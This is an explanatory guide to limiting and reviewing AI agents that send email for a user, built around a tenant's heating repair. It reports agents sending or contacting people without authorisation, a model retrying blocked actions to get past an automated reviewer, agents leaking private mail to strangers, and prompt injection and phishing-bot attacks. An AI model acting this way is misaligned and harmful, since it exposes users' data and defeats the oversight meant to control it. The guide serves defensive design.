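### The smallest set of permissions for the boiler

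The tenant's agent has to write to three firms and read their answers. The scopes it needs depend on who presses "Send":

| Arrangement | Gmail | Microsoft 365 | Who prevents unapproved sending? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent writes the text in the chat and the tenant copies it into an email | gmail.readonly | Mail.Read | The platform |
| The agent saves drafts and the tenant sends them | gmail.readonly and gmail.compose | Mail.ReadWrite | On Gmail, the agent's software; on Microsoft 365, the platform |
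| The agent sends after a confirmation | gmail.readonly and gmail.send | Mail.Read and Mail.Send | The agent's software |

Copying and pasting is the only arrangement on Gmail that lets the agent read the replies while Google's servers block any attempt it makes to send through the Gmail API. For three short emails, this takes the tenant about a minute. If the tenant would rather the agent send the emails, gmail.send is a better choice than gmail.compose because it allows sending without access to the tenant's other drafts. On Microsoft 365, the application should use a user token so that it can't write as anyone else.

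Every option in the table gives the agent more access than it needs. Neither platform lets the tenant limit the basic reading permission to the three conversations about the boiler, so the agent can also read the tenant's bank statements and medical appointments. A separate mailbox would solve this.

The tenant can upload the lease instead of granting access to a whole file store, and can type in the appointment instead of granting calendar access. Withholding calendar access matters more on Microsoft 365, where permission to edit a calendar is enough to send invitations.

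With a finished product, the developer chooses the scopes and the tenant can mostly accept or refuse them. In the setup guide for its Gmail server, Google asks developers to add gmail.modify as well as gmail.readonly and gmail.compose, which is more access than the boiler task requires. The guide also describes a custom setup in which the person configuring the connection selects the scopes, and these limit what the tools can do. A tenant willing to do the technical work could use it to connect an agent with gmail.readonly alone. Other tenants have to rely on switching off tools. Either way, the tenant should disconnect the agent when the boiler works again, because a refresh token can maintain the agent's access long after the task is over.

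### Browser control bypasses scopes

These permissions apply to programs that use a platform's official API. An agent that controls a browser doesn't use the API. If the tenant has logged in to Gmail in that browser, the browser holds a session that identifies the tenant to Google, so Google's servers treat the agent's clicks as the tenant's own. The agent can send, delete and forward email and change settings without having received a scope.

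A tenant could therefore connect an agent with gmail.readonly, which prevents it from sending through that connection, and the agent could still open webmail in a browser and send the email from there. It could do this without malice, simply to finish its task. An allowlist in the sending function won't stop it either, because the message never passes through that function.

The most reliable defence is to keep the agent's browser logged out of any account it shouldn't use. Giving the agent a separate browser profile, with its own logins, does this without disrupting the tenant's work. The agent can then look up heating firms and read their opening hours, but Gmail will show it a login page. It could still submit a firm's "request a quote" form, which needs no account, so the software also has to control what the agent submits on public websites.

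## Asking the user to confirm before a message goes out

An agent's software can require confirmation, or the model can decide when to ask. In a browser, the software has no separate sending tool to block, so much depends on the model stopping to ask before the click that sends something. OpenAI has published test scores for how reliably its models do this.

Confirmation works only if the agent asks and the user notices when something is wrong with the message. The evidence so far comes from coding, not email, and suggests that people are worse at noticing problems than models are at asking for confirmation.

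### OpenAI's three levels

In its guide to computer use, OpenAI sorts actions into three levels. The table gives the entries that matter most for outward contact.

| Level | What happens | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-off | The user takes over and performs the step | The last step of changing a password; getting past a browser's security warning |
| Always confirm | The agent asks immediately before it acts | Sending, posting, submitting or otherwise representing the user to a third party; changing sharing settings; payments |
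| Pre-approval | The agent may go ahead if the user's first request explicitly allowed it | Logging in to a site the user asked it to visit; uploading files; passing on sensitive data for a use the user specifically approved |

A web form can involve two of these levels. Suppose the tenant says, "You can give the heating firms my phone number." The agent may then type the number into a firm's "request a quote" form without asking again. It must still ask before submitting the form, because submitting it means contacting the firm on the tenant's behalf.

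OpenAI wants the agent to do all the safe work first and ask just before the risky step. For the boiler, that means finding the firms and writing the emails before asking anything. If the agent asks "May I contact some heating firms?" at the start, the tenant has no addresses or text to check. A confirmation can group several actions, but it should not include unclear future steps. For example, the agent can ask to "send these three enquiries" but should not add "and accept the best offer", because nobody knows the offers yet.

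Only the user's own words count as permission. If a firm's email says the tenant has already agreed to a call-out fee, the agent should ignore the claim, even if the tenant pasted the email into the chat.

The December 2026 version of the guide has the same three levels as OpenAI's June version but puts more weight on the developer's software. It tells developers to apply the rules in the application itself and points out that a model's request to act is not the user's permission. This matters most when an agent writes its own code, because a single script can email forty people, and a tenant who clicks "Run" on that script hasn't approved forty emails. OpenAI recommends putting the permission check inside the functions the script has to call.

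The software also has to tell the model which messages went out and which didn't. If the tenant approves two of the three enquiries and the model gets back only "done", it will probably report that it has contacted all three firms. If it gets back "failed", it may write to the first two again.

### How Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini ask

By default, Claude asks before it sends a Gmail message, except in Auto mode. Anthropic warns that the automated check used in that mode can miss risky actions. A user who wants to approve every email can choose Manual mode or, where the option exists, set the sending tool to "Always ask".

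Users previously had to choose Auto mode themselves. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an article about the company's coding agent, has an update dated 22 October announcing that Auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. A subscriber who has never opened the settings may therefore have an agent that sends email without asking. Anyone who connected Gmail in August, when Claude asked by default, may want to check which mode Claude is in now.

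Claude's browser extension offers a third mode, Skip, in which Claude doesn't ask for confirmation and no automated check runs. Anthropic advises using it only when the user completely trusts everything involved in the task, including the websites and files. That rules out a mailbox, where strangers write much of the content.

ChatGPT agent combined confirmations with Operator's Watch Mode, which paused the agent if the user became inactive. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the mode stayed on for the rest of the task once the agent's browser had entered a sensitive context, such as a logged-in email account. A user who was watching could catch mistakes throughout the task, including at steps the agent didn't ask them to confirm. But tasks usually took between 5 and 30 minutes, according to OpenAI's help page, and a user could keep the agent running by moving the mouse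 while looking at something else.

Supervision like this doesn't suit OpenAI's dots, which work in the background. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the separate confirmation policy OpenAI wrote for them. Human testers who tried to hijack the dots found weaknesses in how the dots handled sensitive disclosures and asked for confirmation. OpenAI revised the policy, which mitigated the problems in the scenarios it tested. In some of these, the dot had instructions never to ask permission, so a user's blanket "don't check with me" needn't switch off every confirmation.

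Google makes a weaker promise about its Gemini assistant, which "aims to ask" before certain actions when it operates apps on an Android phone, according to *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps*. Gemini may also hand control to the user for steps such as signing in, entering a password or completing a purchase. Google warns that malicious text in an app could trick the agent into sending chat messages. Gemini Spark can carry out tasks on a schedule, and Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps* says some tasks may require confirmation. If a scheduled task runs while the user is offline, the user may be unable to stop an unintended action. Neither document commits Gemini to asking before every message, so a cautious user would avoid scheduling any task that could send one.

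### What a confirmation has to show

OpenAI asks for three things in a confirmation: the action, its risk, and how the agent will make the change or use the data. If sensitive data is involved, the agent should also state what it will share, with whom and why. An agent could follow this advice and still ask, "Shall I email the heating firm your details so that they can quote?" The tenant would learn the purpose but couldn't spot a wrong address. For a message, the user needs to see at least four things:

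| Item | What to show | A mistake it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | Every full address, including the "Cc" and "Bcc" fields | The right name with the wrong person's address |
| Text | The subject and the whole message, with any earlier emails quoted below it | A wrong price, or a private remark further down the thread |
| Attachments | Each file's name, with a way to open the copy that will go out | The whole lease instead of the clause on repairs |
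| Sending account | The name and address the recipient will see | A private complaint sent from a work address |

The software should take the details it asks the user to confirm from the tool call, not from the model's description of it. A model that has confused two people called Martin will confidently write that the email is going to Martin, but the user can tell which Martin from the address.

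Many mail programs hide addresses behind names and collapse quoted text. That is sensible for reading mail, but a confirmation that does the same hides the places where an agent's mistakes are most likely to do harm. On a phone's small screen, the recipients and attachments should come first, because the user can't work them out from the message text. The button should also describe what it does. Labeling it "Send to 3 firms" instead of "Allow" gives a tenant who meant to contact only two another chance to notice the mistake.

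A public post needs slightly different details: the account, the full text and any images, who can see it, and which people it tags.

### Tying approval to one exact message

Suppose the tenant approves an email asking a heating firm for a price. Before it goes out, another firm replies, and the agent adds "I can pay up to £600" to the approved email. If the software records only that the tenant approved "the email to the heating firm", it will send the new version, even though the tenant never approved the added sentence.

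The approval should therefore belong to one exact message and lapse if anything in it changes. Software can do this in five steps:

1. It saves a fixed copy of the message with its recipients, attachments and sending account.
2. It computes a fingerprint of that copy, a short string of characters that would come out differently if any part changed. Programmers call this a hash.
3. It shows the user the fixed copy. If the user accepts, it stores the fingerprint with the approval.
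4. Just before sending, it computes the fingerprint again and refuses to send if the two don't match.
5. After sending, it marks the approval as used, so that the agent can't send a second copy with it. An approval that nobody has used expires after a set time, perhaps an hour.

The safest method is to send the fixed copy itself, without ever asking the model to write out the email again. Storing a Gmail draft's ID isn't enough, because a program can replace the draft's contents without changing its ID. A link to a shared file has a similar weakness, because someone can edit the file after the link is in the email.

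In a browser, the message sits on a web page that can change by itself after the user approves it. OpenAI's sample code for computer use therefore checks a click twice, once when the model requests it and again at the moment of clicking. A similar check for webmail would have to reread the address and text from the page immediately before pressing "Send".

Requiring the sent message to match the approved one exactly can be irritating, since correcting a comma triggers another question. The software can make that question quick to answer by showing only what changed. Letting the model decide which changes are too small to mention would save the tenant a few seconds, but the sentence about the £600 would then go out without the tenant's approval if the model considered it minor.

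OpenAI's tests of dots give another reason for approvals to lapse. In one test, a dot worked through a series of related tasks, and its permissions often changed between tasks without the user saying so. Testers flagged moderate oversteps, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one, in 8.6% of runs with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% of runs with ten. They found no severe cases. In a different test, a dot adapted correctly in all 17 cases where someone explicitly changed its permissions halfway through. The agent seems to respect stated limits but lose track of those it has to infer. A stated expiry is therefore safer than expecting the agent to work out that last week's approval no longer applies.

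The stored copy has another use, because it shows what the user approved if they later dispute a message.

### How often agents fail to ask

In July 2025, OpenAI reported a confirmation recall of 91.0% for ChatGPT agent. Two versions of Operator scored 90.8% and 92.1%. OpenAI said the 91.0% was an underestimate because many apparent failures were errors in the test. It measured recall separately for sending high-stakes communications, where the figure was 99.9%.

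A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.93 for confirmations in general and 0.99 for high-stakes communication. The card doesn't name the measure, but it is presumably recall again. Including the six other models listed, which go back to GPT-5.2, scores ranged from 0.91 to 0.94 in general and from 0.98 to 1.00 for high-stakes communication, so successive models showed no clear improvement in asking for confirmation.

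If a user's agent sent 200 messages a month and every one needed confirmation, it would send on average 200 × (1 − recall) of them each month without asking. This assumes that the test rates carry over to the user's mailbox and that no software holds the messages the model fails to ask about.

| Test result | Recall | Unconfirmed sends a month |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent, all confirmations | 91.0% | 18 |
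| ChatGPT agent, high-stakes communication | 99.9% | 0.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, all confirmations | 93% | 14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high-stakes communication | 99% | 2 |

The high-stakes rows assume that all 200 messages in a month are high-stakes, which would be unusual. If 20 of them were, Sol would send about 13 messages without asking, and on average only 0.2 of those would be high-stakes. Because the scores are rounded, 0.99 could be anything from 0.985 to 0.995, so the 2 in the last row could be anywhere from 1 to 3. The rounding also makes it risky to conclude that Sol is worse than ChatGPT agent, particularly since OpenAI may have changed the test.

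An unconfirmed message isn't necessarily a bad one. Most of the 14 would probably be emails that the user would have approved.

The weakest part of this calculation is the assumption that test rates carry over, and OpenAI's later results give a reason to doubt it. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, the company reported results from harder tests in simulated workplaces with email, messaging and sales software. The instructions were ambiguous and the permissions complicated, but every task had a safe solution. OpenAI counted how often each model contacted outsiders without authorization, both with and without a written policy on when to ask.

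| Model | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 15.6% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 10.6% | 6.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.9% | 8.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.7% | 1.4% |

Sol scored 0.99 on confirming high-stakes communication, but in this test it still made unauthorized contact in 8.4% of cases with the policy in place. How often a model fails to ask evidently depends on how confusing the situation is, so no single score will predict what happens in a particular mailbox. The tests are deliberately difficult, so ordinary users should see lower rates.

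Astra did far better than Sol even without the policy, so most of the improvement must come from the model. The policy, which users get by default, cut the three older models' rates by a third to a half but made little difference to Astra. It did not reduce Astra's rate of data leaks, which was 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it.

Astra may also be more careful about asking when it suspects a test than it would be in a real mailbox. In a simulation of coding work, its written reasoning showed signs of such suspicion in 8.83% of cases, against 2.56% for Sol. This suspicion can't fully explain such a large improvement, but it is a reason not to assume the 1.4% would hold in real use.

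Recall matters much less if the agent sends messages through a tool and the software holds every call to that tool until the user confirms. It still matters when the agent sends through a browser or a less obvious route, such as a calendar invitation.

### How well people review

The best figures on how people respond to confirmations come from Claude Code, which asks developers for permission before it runs commands on their computers. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests. By August 2026, the company's figure was 97%. Anthropic attributes this partly to approval fatigue, in which people who get too many requests stop reading them.

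A high approval rate doesn't prove that by itself. If 97% of the commands are harmless, a perfectly attentive developer will approve 97% of them. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment in which a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. At one point in each session, the vendor replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect, but the testers didn't know that.

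Only 143 of the testers, or 13.6%, rejected the command. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic carried out this study while preparing to make Auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers were also working in an artificial environment where a mistake would do them no harm, and a developer protecting their own files might check more carefully. The findings about commands also may not carry over to emails. A tenant who couldn't judge a line of code can easily see that an email offers too much money, though one wrong letter in an address is probably as easy to miss as a dangerous option in a command.

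People seem to read more carefully when an agent presents something they have an opinion about than when it asks permission for a small step. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed, compared with 3% of its individual requests. The doctors in the trials of AI drafts also paid real attention to the drafts they used, and almost always edited them.

Frequent confirmation requests can also lead users to switch them off. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. An email agent that asks 200 times a month could end up with no confirmations, which would be worse than asking 30 times.

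A rough calculation suggests that the user's ability to catch mistakes matters more than the model's recall. Suppose 10 of the 200 messages contain a serious mistake, the agent asks about 93% of those 10, and the user catches mistakes at the testers' rate of 13.6%.

| | Mistaken messages that go out |
|---|---|
| Recall of 93%, user catches 13.6% | 8.7 |
| Recall of 100%, user catches 13.6% | 8.6 |
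| Recall of 93%, user catches 50% | 5.4 |

In the first row, the agent sends 0.7 mistaken messages a month without asking, and the user approves another 8. If the agent asked about every mistaken message, that would stop only about 0.1 more mistakes a month. If users read the confirmation closely enough to catch half the mistakes, that would stop over three more. The 13.6% catch rate is almost certainly wrong for email, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it much. As long as users miss a fair share of mistakes, making the confirmation easier to check will help more than getting the agent to ask about the last few messages.

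### Asking about fewer messages

One response is selective confirmation, in which the agent asks only about messages that need a decision. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer, Kai, who uses Auto mode for all his coding because he doesn't want to keep clicking "approve". He makes an exception for work that touches other teams. When Claude reviews a colleague's proposed code on his behalf, he turns Auto mode off and checks each review himself.

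Every message reaches somebody, so an agent that sends 200 a month needs another way to decide which ones to ask the user about. If 170 are routine replies to people the user has already approved, the agent can send those without asking and check with the user about the other 30, which is about one a day. A user who gets one question a day is much more likely to read it than a user who has just answered fifty.

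Skipping confirmation for routine messages carries a risk, because something has to decide which messages are routine. A fixed rule is best for what software can check, such as whether an address is on a list, how many recipients there are and whether anything is attached. Software can't easily detect that a polite sentence accepts a price, so the model has to judge that. OpenAI's scores are somewhat reassuring, since its models have consistently been better at stopping for high-stakes communication than for risky actions in general.

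Selective confirmation also differs from vague pre-approval. On its help page for ChatGPT agent, OpenAI warned against requests such as "Check my email and handle everything." A user who makes such a request approves messages that haven't been written yet, to people the user may not have thought of. "Answer the heating firms' questions about the boiler, but don't agree to a price" is just as quick to type and limits what the agent may do.

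### Letting another model review

A developer can have a second model check each action instead of asking the user less often. Anthropic has published the most detail on this approach. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a two-stage review for any action that isn't on a list of harmless ones. The reviewing model first does a quick yes-or-no check that leans towards blocking. If that check flags the action, the same model reasons through the case and makes a final decision. If the action is blocked, the agent looks for a safer way to do the task. The decision goes back to the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

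The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the reviewer to a bad decision. It also removes tool results, such as web pages and files, so that instructions hidden in them can't reach the reviewer.

For email, the missing tool results are a limitation. If the agent writes to an address the tenant never mentioned, a reviewer like this can't tell whether the address came from the firm's website or the model made it up. It also couldn't have caught the misread lease, because it wouldn't have seen the file.

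Anthropic tested this version on three sets of actions:

- On 10,000 ordinary actions by its own staff's agents, it wrongly blocked 0.4%. At that rate, a user with 200 messages a month would see about one needless block.
- On 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data to outsiders, it missed 5.7%.
- On 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, it missed 17%, or about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

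In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. The user had said something related or approved a similar action earlier. In an email exchange, for example, the tenant might say "sort it out with the firm", and the reviewer might take that as permission to accept a £900 repair.

OpenAI's reviewer for dots has a similar weakness. To test it, the company took records of its employees' dots and edited them so that an action became unauthorized, for example by deleting the sentence in which the user had allowed it. It made 30 such cases for each of several categories, including unauthorized communication. The reviewer did well overall but was somewhat weaker when it was unclear what the user had authorized. Two companies have therefore found that a second model, like the agent itself, has trouble judging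 what the user agreed to.

The automated reviewer still did much better than the human testers in Anthropic's experiment. Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%, and its performance didn't fall as the sessions got longer. Testers rejected only six commands that Auto mode would have allowed, so adding human review to the automated check would have raised the share blocked by less than one percentage point.

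With email, the user would probably have a larger role than that. A model can recognize a dangerous command without knowing much about the person who typed the request, but whether an email is a mistake often depends on things only the user knows, such as who is responsible for the boiler or what a client already suspects about the user's costs. Anthropic describes Auto mode as arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

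Automated review also depends on the agent accepting a refusal. OpenAI tested what its models did after a reviewer blocked an action. At its highest level of reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs, mostly by trying something very similar again. GPT-6 Astra never did. When a message is refused, the software should apply the refusal to that recipient and content, whichever tool the agent tries next. Otherwise an agent that can't send an email may put the same text in a calendar invitation.

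Developers can use both kinds of review. OpenAI combines confirmation policies with automated review in ChatGPT Work and in its coding agent, Codex, and reports that these additions improved the results of both Astra and Sol in its workplace tests. For an email agent, the automated reviewer can check all 200 messages for private data and signs of a hijacking, because it doesn't tire. The user then sees the 30 or so that contain a commitment or something personal, or that go to someone new. If the reviewer is unsure whether the user agreed to something, it should ask the user rather than guess, since both companies' reviewers are weakest at judging this.

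## Preventing leaks, wrong recipients and hijacked messages

An email can do harm even if the agent had permission to send it and the user approved it. It may tell the recipient too much, reach someone the user didn't intend, or serve a stranger who influenced the agent through text it read. A check for one of these problems usually misses the others. For example, software that strips out private details won't catch a wrong address.

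### Messages that tell the recipient too much

A list of secret facts protects privacy poorly, because nearly every private fact is fine to share with somebody. A landlord can know a tenant's rent, and a doctor can know about the tenant's asthma, without any leak. In 2004 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed a different test, called contextual integrity, which requires information to flow according to the norms of the setting it came from. Whether a flow is acceptable depends on who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what type of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared, such as medical confidentiality.

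Suppose the tenant's agent finds a hospital letter in the mailbox and tells the heating firms about the asthma to get an earlier slot. The statement is true and might work. But patients decide who else learns what is in their hospital letters, and the tenant never decided to tell the firms. The agent could convey most of the urgency by saying only that the flat has no heating.

A model can recognize a privacy risk and still leak the information while it writes an email. PrivacyLens, a 2024 test by Shao and colleagues, therefore examined what models did when they acted as agents. Those models are long out of date, but *Agents of Chaos*, a February 2026 study by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, found the same problem. The researchers planted personal data in an agent's mailbox and had someone with no authority over the agent ask for it. The agent refused to give out a Social Security number,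 but when the person asked for the whole email, the agent passed it on with the number, a bank account and medical details still in it.

Cai, Huang and Hou (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Privacy Enforcement for Email-Generating LLM Agents under Strategic Information Requests*, tested a way to catch such leaks just before sending. They took 149 tasks, containing 480 sensitive items, from an existing benchmark in which an agent looks through a user's mail and notes and then writes an email. Each task had two versions, one with an ordinary request and one with a request that pushed for exact figures, original records or other details the recipient shouldn't have.

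Their method works like this:

1. When the agent calls the sending tool, software holds the email and captures its recipients, subject and body.
2. The software draws up an "information-release contract" from the user's instruction and the draft. The contract lists what the email must keep, what it should put in more general terms, and what it must not add, such as invented facts or new promises.
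3. A small model on a local machine rewrites the subject and body to fit the contract, changing as little as possible.
4. A larger remote model checks the result. If it finds a leak, the small model tries again, for up to three rounds.
5. The software sends the exact version that passed, or blocks the email if none did.

Cai and colleagues compared this with two simpler methods. One had no rewriter, so the agent itself had to repair any draft that the checker rejected. The other had no checker.

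| Method | Tasks with a leak, ordinary requests | Tasks with a leak, pressing requests |
|---|---|---|
| Checker only | 11.41% | 28.19% |
| Rewriter only | 5.37% | 21.48% |
| Rewriter and checker | 4.03% | 18.79% |

The rewriter accounted for most of the reduction in leaks. On ordinary requests, adding the checker prevented leaks in only two more of the 149 tasks, which could easily be chance. The contract also helped, especially on the pressing tasks. When Cai and colleagues gave the small model the same drafts with a general instruction to reduce privacy leaks, private information leaked in 32.21% of those tasks, compared with 14.77% under the full contract.

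Protecting privacy lowered the share of emails that fully satisfied an ordinary request, from 43.0% with the checker alone to 39.6% with both. The share of usable emails still rose, from 85.2% to 92.6%, because more emails partly satisfied the request. In one case, a school health update that had named the condition and cited test evidence became a general note about health and a care plan, although a school nurse might need the original details.

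Providers of remote models charge by the token, a short piece of text. The combined method also used 17.6% fewer remote tokens than the checker-only method on ordinary requests and 36.6% fewer on pressing ones. These figures exclude the local model's tokens. If those cost as much as remote ones, the savings would shrink to about 5% and 26%. The saving on ordinary requests is also hard to explain, because the checker-only method needed just 0.12 repairs per task, so it may not carry over to other systems. The benefit is clearer on pressing requests, which raised the checker-only method's remote token use by 32% but the combined method's by only 2%.

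A model from the same family as the checker judged what counted as a leak, and people only spot-checked its judgments, so the true rates may be higher. Even on these figures, nearly one in five pressing requests led to a leak. If a heating firm asks to see the whole lease before giving a quote, the agent should ask the tenant first, even if its drafted reply looks harmless.

### The right text in the wrong hands

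The rewriter changes an email's subject and body but not its recipients, so a cleaned email can still go to the wrong people.

In July 2026, ChatGPT reportedly put three lawyers into one email thread when its user wanted competing quotes from them. Such an email can do harm even if every address is correct and every sentence is suitable for each lawyer, because the grouping shows each lawyer who the competitors are. If one of them replies to all with a quote, the others also learn the price they have to beat.

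The tenant could easily miss this when asked to confirm. They would see the addresses of three heating firms, recognize all three and approve. Even a button labeled "Send to 3 firms" is ambiguous, because it could mean one shared email or three private ones. "Send 3 separate emails" would be clearer.

The address fields of an email determine who sees whom:

- Everyone who gets the email can see the addresses in "To" and "Cc". The difference between the two is mostly a matter of manners: "To" is for the people who should act, and "Cc" is for those who only need to know.
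- Addresses in "Bcc" are hidden from the other recipients. This would have kept the lawyers apart, but if the agent puts the list in the wrong field, it exposes everyone at once.
- An ordinary reply goes to the sender, or to another address if the sender has set one for replies. Reply-all also includes everyone in "To" and "Cc".

The safest way to ask several companies for quotes is to email each one separately, and an agent can write three emails as quickly as one. Software can enforce this without understanding the text. If a new email lists addresses from several outside organizations that aren't already in a conversation together, the software can hold the email and ask whether to send it separately to each organization.

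The agent should normally reply only to the sender, but if the landlord was copied in and the agent drops them, they may never learn when the engineer is coming. A good confirmation would therefore show who has been left out as well as who is included. Adding a person is riskier, because the email may include the whole earlier conversation below the new text. If the tenant's agent copies a heating firm into a thread with the landlord, the firm may be able to read an old argument about late rent. The agent can avoid this by sending a new email with only the facts the firm needs.

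Agents can also confuse similar contacts. An address book may hold two people with the same name, or a person's current address next to one from a former job. Agents can struggle to find an address at all. Shapira and colleagues gave their agents only the names of other researchers and told them to send a greeting. When an agent couldn't find the right address, the experimenters had to redirect it. If a search returns more than one plausible match, the agent should ask which to use. If the intended recipient has already written about the matter, the address they used is usually the best choice.

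Some look-alikes are deliberate. A fraudster can register an address that differs from the heating firm's by one letter and send the tenant new bank details. People and models can both miss the changed letter. One advantage of an allowlist of full addresses is that software can compare them character by character and will treat the sender as unknown.

### Private data, untrusted text and a way to send

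A prompt injection can leak the tenant's bank statements only if the agent can read the statements, reads the attacker's text, and has some way to send information out. The programmer Simon Willison calls this combination of private data, untrusted text and outward communication the "lethal trifecta". In 2025, Meta turned the idea into a design rule, the "Rule of Two", under which an agent should have no more than two of the three within one session. An agent that needs all three should work under human supervision. Meta's rule treats access to sensitive systems the same as access to private data, and any change to the outside world the same as communication.

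A mailbox with a send tool gives an agent all three at once, because the inbox holds both the user's private mail and messages from strangers. To break this combination, the tenant could give the agent a separate mailbox, which would remove most of the private data. They could also limit the agent to writing drafts, which would stop it from sending anything as long as it had no other way to send. Or they could have the agent write the enquiries and read the answers themselves, though the agent would still read untrusted text on the firms' websites.

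Wade Foster, who runs the automation service Zapier, recommends the same limit in an interview quoted by Intigriti, a company that organizes rewards for finding security flaws. He says an agent with two of the three is "kind of" safe. That is reasonable advice for protecting the user's data, but it does little to protect recipients, because an agent with nothing private to reveal can still send a stranger a fraudulent message.

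Heaton (2026), in *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?*, describes how Inti De Ceukelaire, a researcher at Intigriti, could make some customer-service bots send phishing emails (messages that trick readers into giving something away) to people he chose. Many such bots will email a customer a copy of the conversation, and some didn't properly check who was asking. The phishing email came from the company's real support address, so the recipient had good reason to trust it. De Ceukelaire earned more than $50,000 in rewards for flaws he found in customer-service bots.

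The bot should send transcripts only to an address that the customer has already verified, and software should copy the conversation instead of letting the model compose the email. Heaton advises companies to list every action their bot can take and to ask the vendor how it verifies a sender, because anyone can forge a "From" address. De Ceukelaire also found that an automatic out-of-office reply could make a bot act on someone's behalf. The old rule that automatic responders shouldn't answer automatic messages would help here too.

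### How well models resist prompt injection

Models have become much harder to hijack, but how much harder depends on the test. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026, it reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1.000 against known attacks that arrive through connected services such as a mailbox, compared with 0.649 for GPT-5.1. Sol scored 0.910 on a set of stronger attacks through search and function calls.

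A perfect score mainly meant that the test had become too easy. In August, OpenAI added results against GPT-Red, a model it had trained to attack other models. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), 3.77% of GPT-Red's indirect attacks succeeded against Sol. By September, OpenAI had retired both of the older tests and was comparing Sol with GPT-6 Astra on harder ones:

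| Test | Attacks that succeeded, GPT-5.6 Sol | Attacks that succeeded, GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red, direct | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| GPT-Red, indirect | 3.77% | 0.21% |
| Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% |

In a direct attack, the person talking to the model tries to override the developer's instructions. In an indirect attack, the attacker's instructions are in something the model reads, such as an email or web page. The figures for indirect attacks matter most for the tenant's agent. For a customer-service bot, the figures for direct attacks matter as well, because the attacker is the person typing in the chat.

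Gray Swan, a security company, measured how often at least one of up to 15 attempts succeeded, and the result was 8.5%. Allowing repeated attempts is closer to a real attack on a mailbox, since an attacker can easily send more emails. The result shows that a determined attacker has a realistic chance against a model that resists 99.79% of single attempts in another test. It doesn't predict the share of inboxes that will fall to an attacker, because the company's curated attacks aim at serious harm such as data theft and unauthorized payments.

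The Decoder reports that no attack on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in 129 test scenarios, and that attackers got through within 15 attempts in 2.0% of cases on a Gray Swan test. That rate is lower than the other company's 8.5%, but the two companies may not have used the same set of attacks, so the figures aren't a fair ranking.

Tests with human attackers can overstate how secure an agent is. Willison describes a challenge in which 6,000 attempts to extract a secret from an agent by email all failed. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and had explicit rules against revealing credentials or running commands because of an email. But people may not be very good at these attacks. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes how the company trained an automated attacker, which broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, while human testers succeeded in 13% of them. Willison took the 6,000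 failures as a sign of real progress, but still advised against relying on a model where an attack could do irreversible damage. Sending email carries that risk, because a message can't be taken back once somebody has read it.

### Agents that obeyed strangers

Some attackers can give an agent instructions openly. In a study by Shapira and colleagues, twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break a group of agents with their own email accounts and access to shared chat servers. Each agent had an owner who had set it up and controlled it, but the agents also carried out most requests from other people, as long as the requests didn't look obviously harmful.

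One researcher complained to an agent about a lost email, said time was short and asked for a list of recent messages. The agent gave him records of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him. When he asked for the text, it also sent the contents of nine unrelated emails. Another agent refused to arrange a meeting with its owner because the request seemed suspicious, but disclosed the owner's private email address.

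The agent that disclosed the 124 records and the one that passed on the Social Security number both ran on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model. But a stronger model didn't solve the problem. Two agents running on Claude Opus 4.6, which withstood the 6,000 emails, carried out most of a stranger's commands, including listing and transferring files. The explicit rules in the email challenge probably account for part of the difference. The type of request might too, since the challenge was to extract something plainly secret, while a list of files may not look secret.

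The experimenters had given the agents unusually wide powers and let untrusted people talk to them directly, which the security advice for OpenClaw, the software they used, warns against. But any agent that answers email is open to untrusted people by design. The experimenters wanted to find out whether such failures could happen, and their results don't show how often they do.

The agent's software should identify who is giving an instruction before the model reads it. The agent should follow instructions only if they come through the user's own logged-in account, because a display name doesn't prove who sent a message. Other people can ask questions, and the software can limit what the agent can look up for them. For example, a heating engineer who emails the tenant's agent needs only the appointment details and the boiler's model number. If the agent has no tool for searching the mailbox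 while it handles that email, the sender can't get it to list the mailbox's contents.

### Tracing where an address came from

Another defence is to trace each part of a message back to its source. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that records whether each value in a tool call came from the user's request, a trusted source such as the address book, or an untrusted one such as an incoming email. It also records whether the agent copied the value, derived it from something else or made it up.

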